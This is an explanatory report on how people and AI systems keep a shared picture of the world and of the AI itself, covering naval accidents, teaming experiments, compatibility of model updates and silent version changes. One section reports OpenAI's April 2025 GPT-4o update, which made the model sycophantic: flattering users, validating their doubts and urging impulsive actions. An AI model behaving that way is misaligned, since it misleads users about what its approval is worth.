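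A change of track number may have made things worse. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same plane as 4131, and when the ships' data link matched the two tracks, the Vincennes's system switched to 4131. Later analysts have pointed out that the number 4474 was then assigned to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked what 4474 was doing could have been given that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. This would explain the reports of a descent, but it is a reconstruction, and the Navy's investigators put more weight on stress.

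In Endsley's terms, several people failed at the level of perception while the machine beside them had the right data. The displays made this failure easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether a plane was climbing. An up or down arrow might have helped more than any improvement to the radar. The changed track number shows that shared awareness also requires people and software to use the same name for the same thing, and when the software changes a name, everyone using the old one has to know.

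### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in busy waters near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors. It involved no AI and hardly any uncertainty about the outside world. The Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, both published reports.

The captain had noticed that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. While making the change on the touch screens, the sailors also moved the steering to that console without realizing it. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console.

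The ship has two propeller shafts, and the sailors had to transfer control of each one separately. When the order came to slow down, the sailor at the second console believed he was slowing both, but he controlled only the port shaft. The starboard propeller kept driving the ship forward, which swung it left, towards the tanker. The crew worked out what had happened too late to prevent the collision, which came about three minutes after the report of lost steering.

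Dietterich briefly writes that the crew thought one slider controlled both engines, which agrees with the investigators about the speed controls but leaves out the steering. All of the crew's missing knowledge was about the state of the ship's own equipment, specifically which console had the steering and which shafts each control governed. Both facts were available with certainty in the software, so the sailors needed only a display they could not misread, and no Bayesian updating was necessary.

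Better screens would have solved only part of the problem. The NTSB criticized the touch-screen controls but gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew was running the steering in a backup mode that let one console take control without the other's agreement. Some sailors on the bridge were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a different steering system. Rochlin and his colleagues had credited crew turnover with much of a carrier's effectiveness, but on the McCain turnover put sailors at controls they had not properly learned.

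### Experiments with software teammates

Accidents show how badly a mismatch can end, but they can't show how much a given remedy would help. For that we need experiments, and the longest-running line of them concerns drones. Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues built a simulated drone mission for a team of three who communicate by text chat. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies, and a photographer takes pictures of targets. Each has information that the others need. In a study that they published in 2018, two participants worked with one of three kinds of pilot:

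- a software pilot, designed to act as a "synthetic teammate" (ten teams)
- another participant, new to the task (ten teams)
- a trained experimenter who sent and requested information at the right times (ten teams)

Teams with the software pilot performed about as well overall as teams with a novice human pilot, but they processed their targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter as pilot did best. A related analysis of the teams' messages found that teams with the software pilot exchanged less information and, in particular, volunteered less of it. Volunteering information was associated with better team awareness.

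The researchers measured awareness by introducing sudden changes and recording whether the people who needed to know about each one found out in time to respond, rather than by freezing the simulation. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) describes the idea behind this approach, that team awareness lies in getting information to the right member at the right time. The approach suits a team better than SAGAT in one respect, because it would detect the problem when members each know a great deal but tell one another nothing. The software pilot in these studies was a hand-built model with a limited vocabulary, and a modern language model would communicate far more fluently. The finding that will still apply is probably that the trained experimenter improved a team mainly by timing messages well.

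### Showing people what lies behind the advice

Many AI systems give a recommendation without the facts behind it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested the effect of showing people those facts first. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided in each of ten scenarios whether to land a probe. All of them saw six charts of the proposed landing path. Some also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry beforehand. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The experiment had two phases with 90 people in each. The AI's recommendation was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under particular weather conditions that participants had to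 discover.

| | Without the state of the world | With the state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| AI always right: initial agreement with it | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| AI always right: final agreement | about 90% | about 90% |
| AI right 60% of the time: initial agreement | 60–75% | 55–70% |

When the AI was always right, people without the background information made worse initial decisions but caught up by following its advice, so the final decisions did not show the benefit of the extra screens. When the AI was wrong, final agreement with its recommendations fell towards 40% as people received more information about the world, a statistically significant effect. People with more information also reported more effort and mental demand.

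People who saw the state of the world also judged whether conditions were risky, and then learned the AI's judgement on the same question, which was correct in every scenario of both phases. Some of the benefit may have come from that reliable second opinion. The researchers also write that their technique calibrated people's trust, but the background information had no significant effect on answers to the questionnaire about the AI's capabilities, even though it changed what people did with the AI's advice. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, participants had no time limit.

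### Common ground with a language model

Linguists use the term common ground for what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) adapted a classic puzzle to test whether people can build common ground with an AI. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 similar-looking pieces and must reproduce the pattern from the Helper's instructions. In half of the teams, the Helper also received pictures of the Worker's progress. The study paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, now an older model, which played the Helper in half of the teams and the Worker in the rest. Each team did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces.

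Teams of one person and GPT-4.1 completed significantly more puzzles correctly with a shared view, which let the Helper see the Worker's progress. Two human partners who lose a shared view normally make up for it by talking more and asking more questions. Without the shared view, the teams with GPT-4.1 used about as many words as they did with it, and made fewer clarifications and corrections. In one exchange, a person asked whether a piece was in the right place, and the model replied that it could not see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

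People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Some began referring to pieces by the model's internal identification numbers, such as "ID16". These are short and precise, but the user has to remember which piece each number stands for. Like the track numbers on the Vincennes, they also depend on the software keeping its numbering fixed.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view and was designed mainly to check that the benchmark works. Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. Newer models may well ask better questions, but the advantage of a shared view is more likely to persist because it lets either partner catch an error without first suspecting one.

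### What most teaming experiments have tested

These experiments are unusual in looking closely at awareness. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 papers containing 54 experiments on human and AI teams. The most common arrangement, in 34 papers, was one person with one AI. Sixteen experiments used teamwork games and twelve had people classify objects. In 18, the person accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and made the final decision. Experiments with larger teams included either several people or several AI systems, but none included several of both.

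The existing evidence is mostly about one person working with one AI, a much simpler problem than running an aircraft carrier or an office where a dozen employees supervise a few dozen agents. With one person and one AI, information can't reach the wrong colleague, and nobody has to work out who already knows what. The storm example requires two jobs that start out separate. The review searched for the phrase "human-AI team", so it probably missed research that uses the older term "human-autonomy team", including some of the drone studies. Even among the experiments they did find, Hughes and Habli doubt how far results carry over from one to another, because the teams differed so much in structure.

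### Is the AI a teammate or a tool?

Some researchers reject the language of teams. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that people should treat AI as a powerful tool under human control, and that calling it a teammate misleads designers and users. Software can't make commitments or take responsibility for a mistake as a teammate can, and a user who thinks of it as a colleague may trust it too much or feel less responsible for the result. The research literature offers little support for the term. Hughes and Habli found that current definitions don't clearly distinguish an AI teammate from a "mere tool", except by whether people perceive it as a teammate.

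Humr and colleagues argue that shared awareness requires two or more rational agents, and that autonomous systems fall short because they cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, lack the variety of responses that a complex environment demands, and have no equivalent of pain and pleasure to guide them. If they are right, people and AI cannot share awareness, however the displays are designed.

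In practice, most of the problem remains whichever word we use. The McCain's steering console was clearly a tool, and ten people died after its users misread its state. SAGAT-style questions don't require a theory of machine minds either, because they compare an operator's answers and a program's output with the facts. Similarly, the National Academies use "self-awareness" to mean that an AI can track its own performance and limits, and they explicitly exclude consciousness. Humr and colleagues may be right about awareness in some richer sense, but the valve calculation doesn't require it.

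Shneiderman's point about responsibility still holds despite this reply. Measuring awareness does not make software answerable for an accident, and a company could use the word "teammate" to obscure which person was responsible. The dispute also involves a design choice. A designer who thinks of the AI as a tool will concentrate on making its state easy to read, which the McCain's crew needed. One who thinks of it as a teammate is more likely to have it volunteer information and ask questions, which neither the software pilot nor GPT-4.1 did well enough. An AI that works for hours between human checks needs both, and it can have both while the people in charge remain responsible.

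## What people believe about the AI, and how updates break it

An operator and an AI can agree about the state of a storage tank and still work together badly, because the operator also has to decide whether to accept the AI's next recommendation. Checking every answer would remove most of the reason for having the AI, and she often lacks the time or the data to do so. She therefore relies on her mental model of the AI, built from experience with one version. If the developer replaces that version, the new one may err in different situations from the ones she has learned to expect.

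### Learning where a model errs

A model's error boundary separates the inputs it gets wrong from those it gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that returns true or false for each input, depending on whether the model's answer is correct. The decision boundary, which is easily confused with it, separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another. If a model predicts which patients will return to hospital, its decision boundary separates the patients it expects back from the rest. Its error boundary might separate young patients with low blood pressure, for whom its predictions are always wrong, from everyone else.

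The operator's mental model is her guess at the AI's error boundary. Where the guess is wrong, she either accepts a wrong answer or overrides a right one. She and the AI may also have different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, which his records don't mention, while the AI may have lab results she hasn't seen. Errors that follow a simple rule in the AI's data can then look random to her.

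To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues built an online game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes come past, and the player labels each one defective or not. An AI called Marvin suggests a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right label but earns the player nothing.

| | Accept Marvin's label | Compute it oneself |
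|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | +4 cents | 0 |
| Marvin is wrong | −16 cents | 0 |

The game generates the correct labels at random, so nobody can become a better inspector. The only thing to learn is when Marvin errs. With Marvin right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns, on average,

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0

cents per object, the same as computing everything. A player who knows the error boundary perfectly accepts the right 80% and computes the rest, for 3.2 cents per object. Any money a player makes therefore comes from knowing where Marvin fails.

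Most players did learn, but with setbacks. For one worker, Marvin erred on small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue ones. Once she had learned about the blue ones, she made another mistake on a red one. She settled on the right rule only after that, and most of her bad decisions came before about round 45.

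Workers did worse when Marvin's errors followed two separate rules (red squares, or small circles) than when they followed one, and scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. Workers did worst when the errors were partly random. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half throughout. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. That probably also removed some who were trying and failing, so people may be worse at this than the results suggest.

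### An update that left teams worse off

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, then changed Marvin in the middle of the game. (This is the short version of a conference paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019).) Players labelled 150 objects, and at the 75th Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. There were three groups:

- **Same boundary.** Marvin became more accurate, but the rule describing its errors did not change.
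- **Compatible update.** Marvin's errors shrank to a subset of the old ones. If it used to fail on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares.
- **Incompatible update.** Marvin now failed on some objects that it used to get right.

The researchers compared these groups with players whose Marvin stayed at 80% for the whole game. Compatible updates raised the teams' scores. Teams that got the incompatible update scored lower than the players who had received no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Their scores dropped after the change, then levelled off again as they worked out the new rule.

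The payoffs make this result less surprising. For a player with perfect knowledge, the better Marvin is worth 3.4 cents per object instead of 3.2. That adds up to 15 cents over the 75 remaining objects, and a single extra mistaken acceptance while relearning cancels that gain because it costs 16 cents. If relearning takes five such mistakes, a player needs 400 objects to earn the money back. So the experiment doesn't show that an incompatible update is worse forever. The more accurate Marvin should earn players more in a long enough game, so the value of an update depends on how long people work with it before the next one arrives.

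### The compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs built for the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues carry the idea over to people. An update is compatible with a particular user if, wherever she trusts the AI and the old model was right, the new model is right too. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that leaves trust out. It is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

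C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Their motivating example is a doctor who uses an AI to predict which discharged patients will be readmitted. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a new model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

Put numbers on this for 1,000 patients. The old model errs on 50 of them, all younger. The new one gets those 50 right and errs on 20 others, all elderly. Of the 950 patients the old model got right, the new one still gets 930 right, so

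C = 930 / 950 = 0.98

Suppose the doctor double-checks the AI on younger patients, catches its errors there, and accepts what it says about the elderly. She catches all 50 of the old model's errors but none of the new model's 20. The team goes from no mistakes to 20, even though the update cut the AI's errors by more than half and scored 98% for compatibility.

The score reaches 0 only if the new model fails on everything the old one got right. According to the paper, it will be 0 if all the new model's errors are new, but in the example all 20 errors are new and the score is 930/950. That is the lowest possible score for an update from 50 errors to 20, because such an update can break at most 20 correct answers. Every such update therefore scores between about 98% and 100%, whether or not it wrecks the doctor's mental model.

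The measure would be more useful to her if it covered only the patients on whom she trusts the AI. If 300 of the 1,000 are elderly, the new model keeps 280 of the 300 correct answers she relies on, or 93%. This measure is closer to the user-specific definition, and a hospital could compute it from its records if it knew which recommendations its doctors accept without checking.

### Training a model to avoid new errors

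Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared them on three kinds of prediction. They measured performance by ROC area, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

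| Model type | Prediction | ROC area, old | ROC area, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Loan default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Loan default | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

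The hospital mortality result for logistic regression is alarming. The updated model was clearly better at ranking patients, yet it got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong. This result calls for some caution because ROC area depends only on how a model ranks patients, while the compatibility score also depends on the cut-off between predicting death and predicting survival. If the old model was right on a share *a* of patients, a score of 0.40 means that the new one can be right on at most 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*). Unless *a* was below 62.5%, the new model got fewer patients right overall. A shift in the cut-off might therefore explain part of the low compatibility score. The increase from 200 to 5,000 examples is also larger than in most retraining.

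The remedy is a change to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let *L* be the usual loss on one example, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The new loss is

L_c = L + λ × D

where the dissonance *D* equals *L* if the old model got the example right and 0 if it got it wrong. In effect, examples that the old model got right count 1 + λ times. Suppose the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. With λ set to 2, the loss is 1.53 if the old model had this example right and still 0.51 if it hadn't.

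Raising λ increases compatibility but lowers accuracy. On all three datasets, accuracy fell fairly slowly at first and faster later, so a developer could remove some of the new errors with little loss of performance. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later fitted the penalty to individual users and got better trade-offs on average, though results varied widely between users.

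### Broken answers in language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, and researchers mostly measure it by counting negative flips, which are answers that an update changes from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases. In the readmission example, that rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

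Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips when a developer replaces the general model underneath an application. They fitted old and new versions of small open models, including Llama and Phi models, to the same tasks in the same way. The table shows some of their results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The compatibility scores in the last column follow from their figures.

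| Update and test | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | Negative flips, share of all cases | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 0.86 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 0.96 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 0.80 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 0.41 |

Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the HellaSwag score by only 0.2 points, but about one answer in ten went from right to wrong and about one in ten went from wrong to right. Someone who had learned which questions the old model could handle would have had a good deal to relearn.

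Echterhoff and colleagues report that negative flips become rarer as the gain in accuracy grows. If this holds generally, larger improvements should break fewer cases, but part of the pattern arises because negative flips are counted as a share of all cases. Phi 1 got only 3.4% of the maths problems right, so an update could not break more than 3.4% of all cases. The update broke more than half of the problems Phi 1 had got right, so anyone who had learned where Phi 1 was dependable could no longer rely on the model for most of those problems.

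Their remedy is to further train the new model's adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task. If the model in training already predicts the right token (a word or piece of a word), they train it towards the new model's predictions for that token. Otherwise, they train it towards the old model's. This cut negative flips by 40% for the Llama update on HellaSwag and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the result combines knowledge from both models. It helped much less when the old model was weak. For Phi 1 to 1.5 on the maths problems, flips fell by only 2% and accuracy dropped by three points.

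They also think developers should try to preserve some of the old model's mistakes. If the new version can't get a question right, it may as well be wrong in the same way, since users may have learned to cope with the familiar error. The idea is reasonable, but they tested it on benchmarks, without any users.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested several ways to detect which answers an update is likely to have broken, using five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new model answered "howler monkey". On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of a broken answer when the researchers already knew the old answer was right. Without that knowledge, which a deployed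 system usually lacks, low confidence was only somewhat better than chance.

They also found that, on one multiple-choice test, the answers that updates broke were largely ones the old model had given with low confidence. On programming problems, this pattern was weak or absent, depending on the update, so a programmer can't assume that an update will preserve the old model's high-confidence answers.

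Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some broken answers but lost correct answers from the new one. Of the three cases they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems, on a 164-problem benchmark. They had also picked the warning sign after seeing the results. Keeping the old model as a fallback doesn't look like much of a solution yet, at least for models of this size.

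### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People form beliefs about what it means when an AI agrees with them, which benchmarks that count right and wrong answers don't measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

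OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

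OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small sample of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the measurements despite the testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April it could see this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

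On an aircraft carrier, a vague misgiving from someone who knows the equipment would have been enough to stop the work. OpenAI has since reached a similar conclusion and promised to block releases based on qualitative signals, even when user tests look good. This account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't give the number of testers who had misgivings, so outsiders can't tell how clear the warning was. Testers may also have misgivings about many updates that turn out fine.

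For users, the update changed what the model's approval was worth. Imagine someone who asks it about business plans, half of them good. Suppose the old version approved 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Its approval then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

If the new version approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, the same approval raises the chance that a plan is good to only 54%. A user who still reads "great idea" in the old way will be far too confident, and a single conversation gives her little reason to suspect it. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Companies that build on a provider's model run a similar risk. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that an update can silently change how those companies' products behave.

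### When a better model outweighs relearning

The only evidence here that an update can hurt a human and AI team comes from paid online workers sorting imaginary objects. In real work, the harm could be larger or smaller. The players found out after every object whether they had been right, while the doctor has to wait weeks to learn whether a patient comes back, and may never hear, so she would relearn more slowly. But she also knows medicine, so an absurd recommendation might make her suspicious, whereas the players could judge Marvin only by its record.

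If users never had a good mental model of the old version, an update can't disrupt it much. That may be the case with language models, whose errors are often irregular and which can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The game had a similar condition, in which Marvin's errors were partly random and players hardly learned the boundary at all.

The bigger objection is that models now improve so fast that a user might do better to forget the error boundary and accept everything. The game's payoffs make it possible to say when. Accepting every answer from a model with accuracy *a* earns 4*a* − 16(1 − *a*) cents per object. This exceeds the 3.2 cents of a player with perfect knowledge of the 80% model once

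*a* > 0.96

A jump from 80% to 85% accuracy is far too small to make the old knowledge unnecessary, but a jump to 97% would be enough. The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake. If wrongly accepting the AI's answer costs $4 instead of 16 cents, accuracy has to pass 99.8%. High-reliability organizations work where mistakes do the most harm, so they would be the last to benefit from abandoning mental models.

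Retraining people after each update is the obvious alternative, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that it would be practical, because updates are frequent, can change where many errors occur, and may be impossible to summarize in terms a person can use. A user who has to find the new errors herself learns more slowly as the model improves, because she sees fewer of them. The model makes an error in one of every five cases at 80% accuracy, but only one in fifty at 98%. At 98%, the doctor would need to see about 500 patients to encounter ten errors, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

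## Knowing which version is running

Operators can't start relearning where an AI errs until they know it has changed. Dietterich's requirement that a team know its AI's version is harder to meet than it sounds, because the name on the screen identifies at most part of the system that produces the answers.

### What counts as a version

Changes to other parts of an AI system can alter its answers as much as changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), even though people usually think of a version as a particular set of weights.

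| Part of the system | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further |
| Numerical precision | The company running the model stores the same weights in fewer bits to save money |
| System prompt | Someone rewrites the standing instructions that accompany every conversation |
| Safety classifiers | A new filter blocks requests that the old one let through |
| Tools | A tool starts returning its results in a different format |
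| Retrieval | Someone adds files to the documents that the AI searches |
| Routing | Requests go to another model or a differently configured server |

Two people are using the same version only if every row matches.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) found large differences between systems with the same model name. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. On the website it averaged 5.5, with thirteen scores of 0, one of 40 and one of 42. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 attempts on its website but gave 25 every time through its API.

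Grok 4's ratings on Grok's website also changed over time. They ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025 and from 70 to 75 two weeks later, while the API average did not move. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of a change, although Musk had reposted a message about an update to the system prompts. This looks like a silent update, a change to a deployed system's behaviour that isn't disclosed with a named version and date. The study used a single contested claim and a few manual runs on each website, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

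### Family names, aliases and snapshots

A family name such as "GPT-5" covers a product line. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a deployed model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. A company whose software calls an alias gets each new model without changing its own code.

Keeping the same alias across releases is convenient, but it hides the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Like the track number on the Vincennes, the alias stayed in use after what it referred to had changed.

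Aliases can also leave teammates using different versions without realizing it. Suppose two colleagues both say they use GPT-5, but one calls an alias that switched to a newer version yesterday and the other calls a fixed snapshot. When the first reports that the AI has started misreading invoices, the second can't reproduce the problem and may conclude that the first made a mistake.

An AI can misreport which model it is, because its answer comes from its training text or its system prompt, and either can be wrong. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text that ChatGPT had written. Many APIs also return the model's name in a separate field, which is better evidence but still depends on the provider labelling its systems correctly.

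### Knight Capital, 2012

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight servers was running old software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and Knight did not retest the feature.

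In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades.

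Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders carrying the flag began to trigger Power Peg there too. Going back to an earlier version is usually safe, but the old software had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server. Software could also have found it by comparing the versions on all eight servers and raising an alarm if any differed. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August incident.

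### Misrouted requests to Claude, 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

The first involved routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for forthcoming support for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so anyone who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up messages. One programmer could therefore keep getting poor responses while a colleague using the same model saw nothing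 wrong.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from numerical precision. The servers calculated the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format, but a compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits. Parts of the system then ranked different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Engineers had worked around an early form of the problem in December 2024. In late August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug.

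Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small shares are also hard to catch. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the chance that 100 independent test requests include even one of them is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

and one poor answer in 100 looks like ordinary variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

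### Products that choose the model

Anthropic's routing error was an accident, but some products switch models by design. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The following month, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen.

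A router makes an AI's error rate depend on the mix of models. Suppose the fast model gets 10% of a certain kind of question wrong and the reasoning model gets 2% wrong. If the router sends 30% of these questions to the reasoning model, users see an error rate of

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

If the provider raises the share to 60%, the rate falls to 5.2%, even though neither model has changed. This is an improvement, but it also changes which questions people can safely leave unchecked.

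Providers also redirect requests when they retire a model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026. The old name still works, so customers' software keeps running and they may not notice the change. Without the redirect, their software would have stopped with an error, which is disruptive but makes the change obvious.

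### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| A public list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
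| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match a response to the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, but the report does not specify which of them OpenAI tested. Anthropic did best here because it names the snapshot it tested, although some of its results come from other internal versions. Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, but fewer than half consistently record changes in how existing models behave. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.

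The same model can also behave differently when bought from another company. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody else scored them independently. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a provider may keep much better records internally.

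### When an audit expires

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias, and accepts each audit for up to a year. That makes sense only if the tool behaves much the same all year. Facchini tested this assumption by asking models to decide how much to invest in a startup and varying the founder's name and university.

One of the models was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It received the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 requests each time. Founders from elite universities received more money in both years, but the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of nine effects of gender, origin and university found a significant difference between the two years (*p* = 0.005), although none of the nine changes was significant on its own after the strictest correction for multiple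 tests. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the premium was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In 2025, the software did not record the model name that OpenAI's servers returned, so the claim that GPT-4.1 answered is based on the code that sent the requests. The results also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model.

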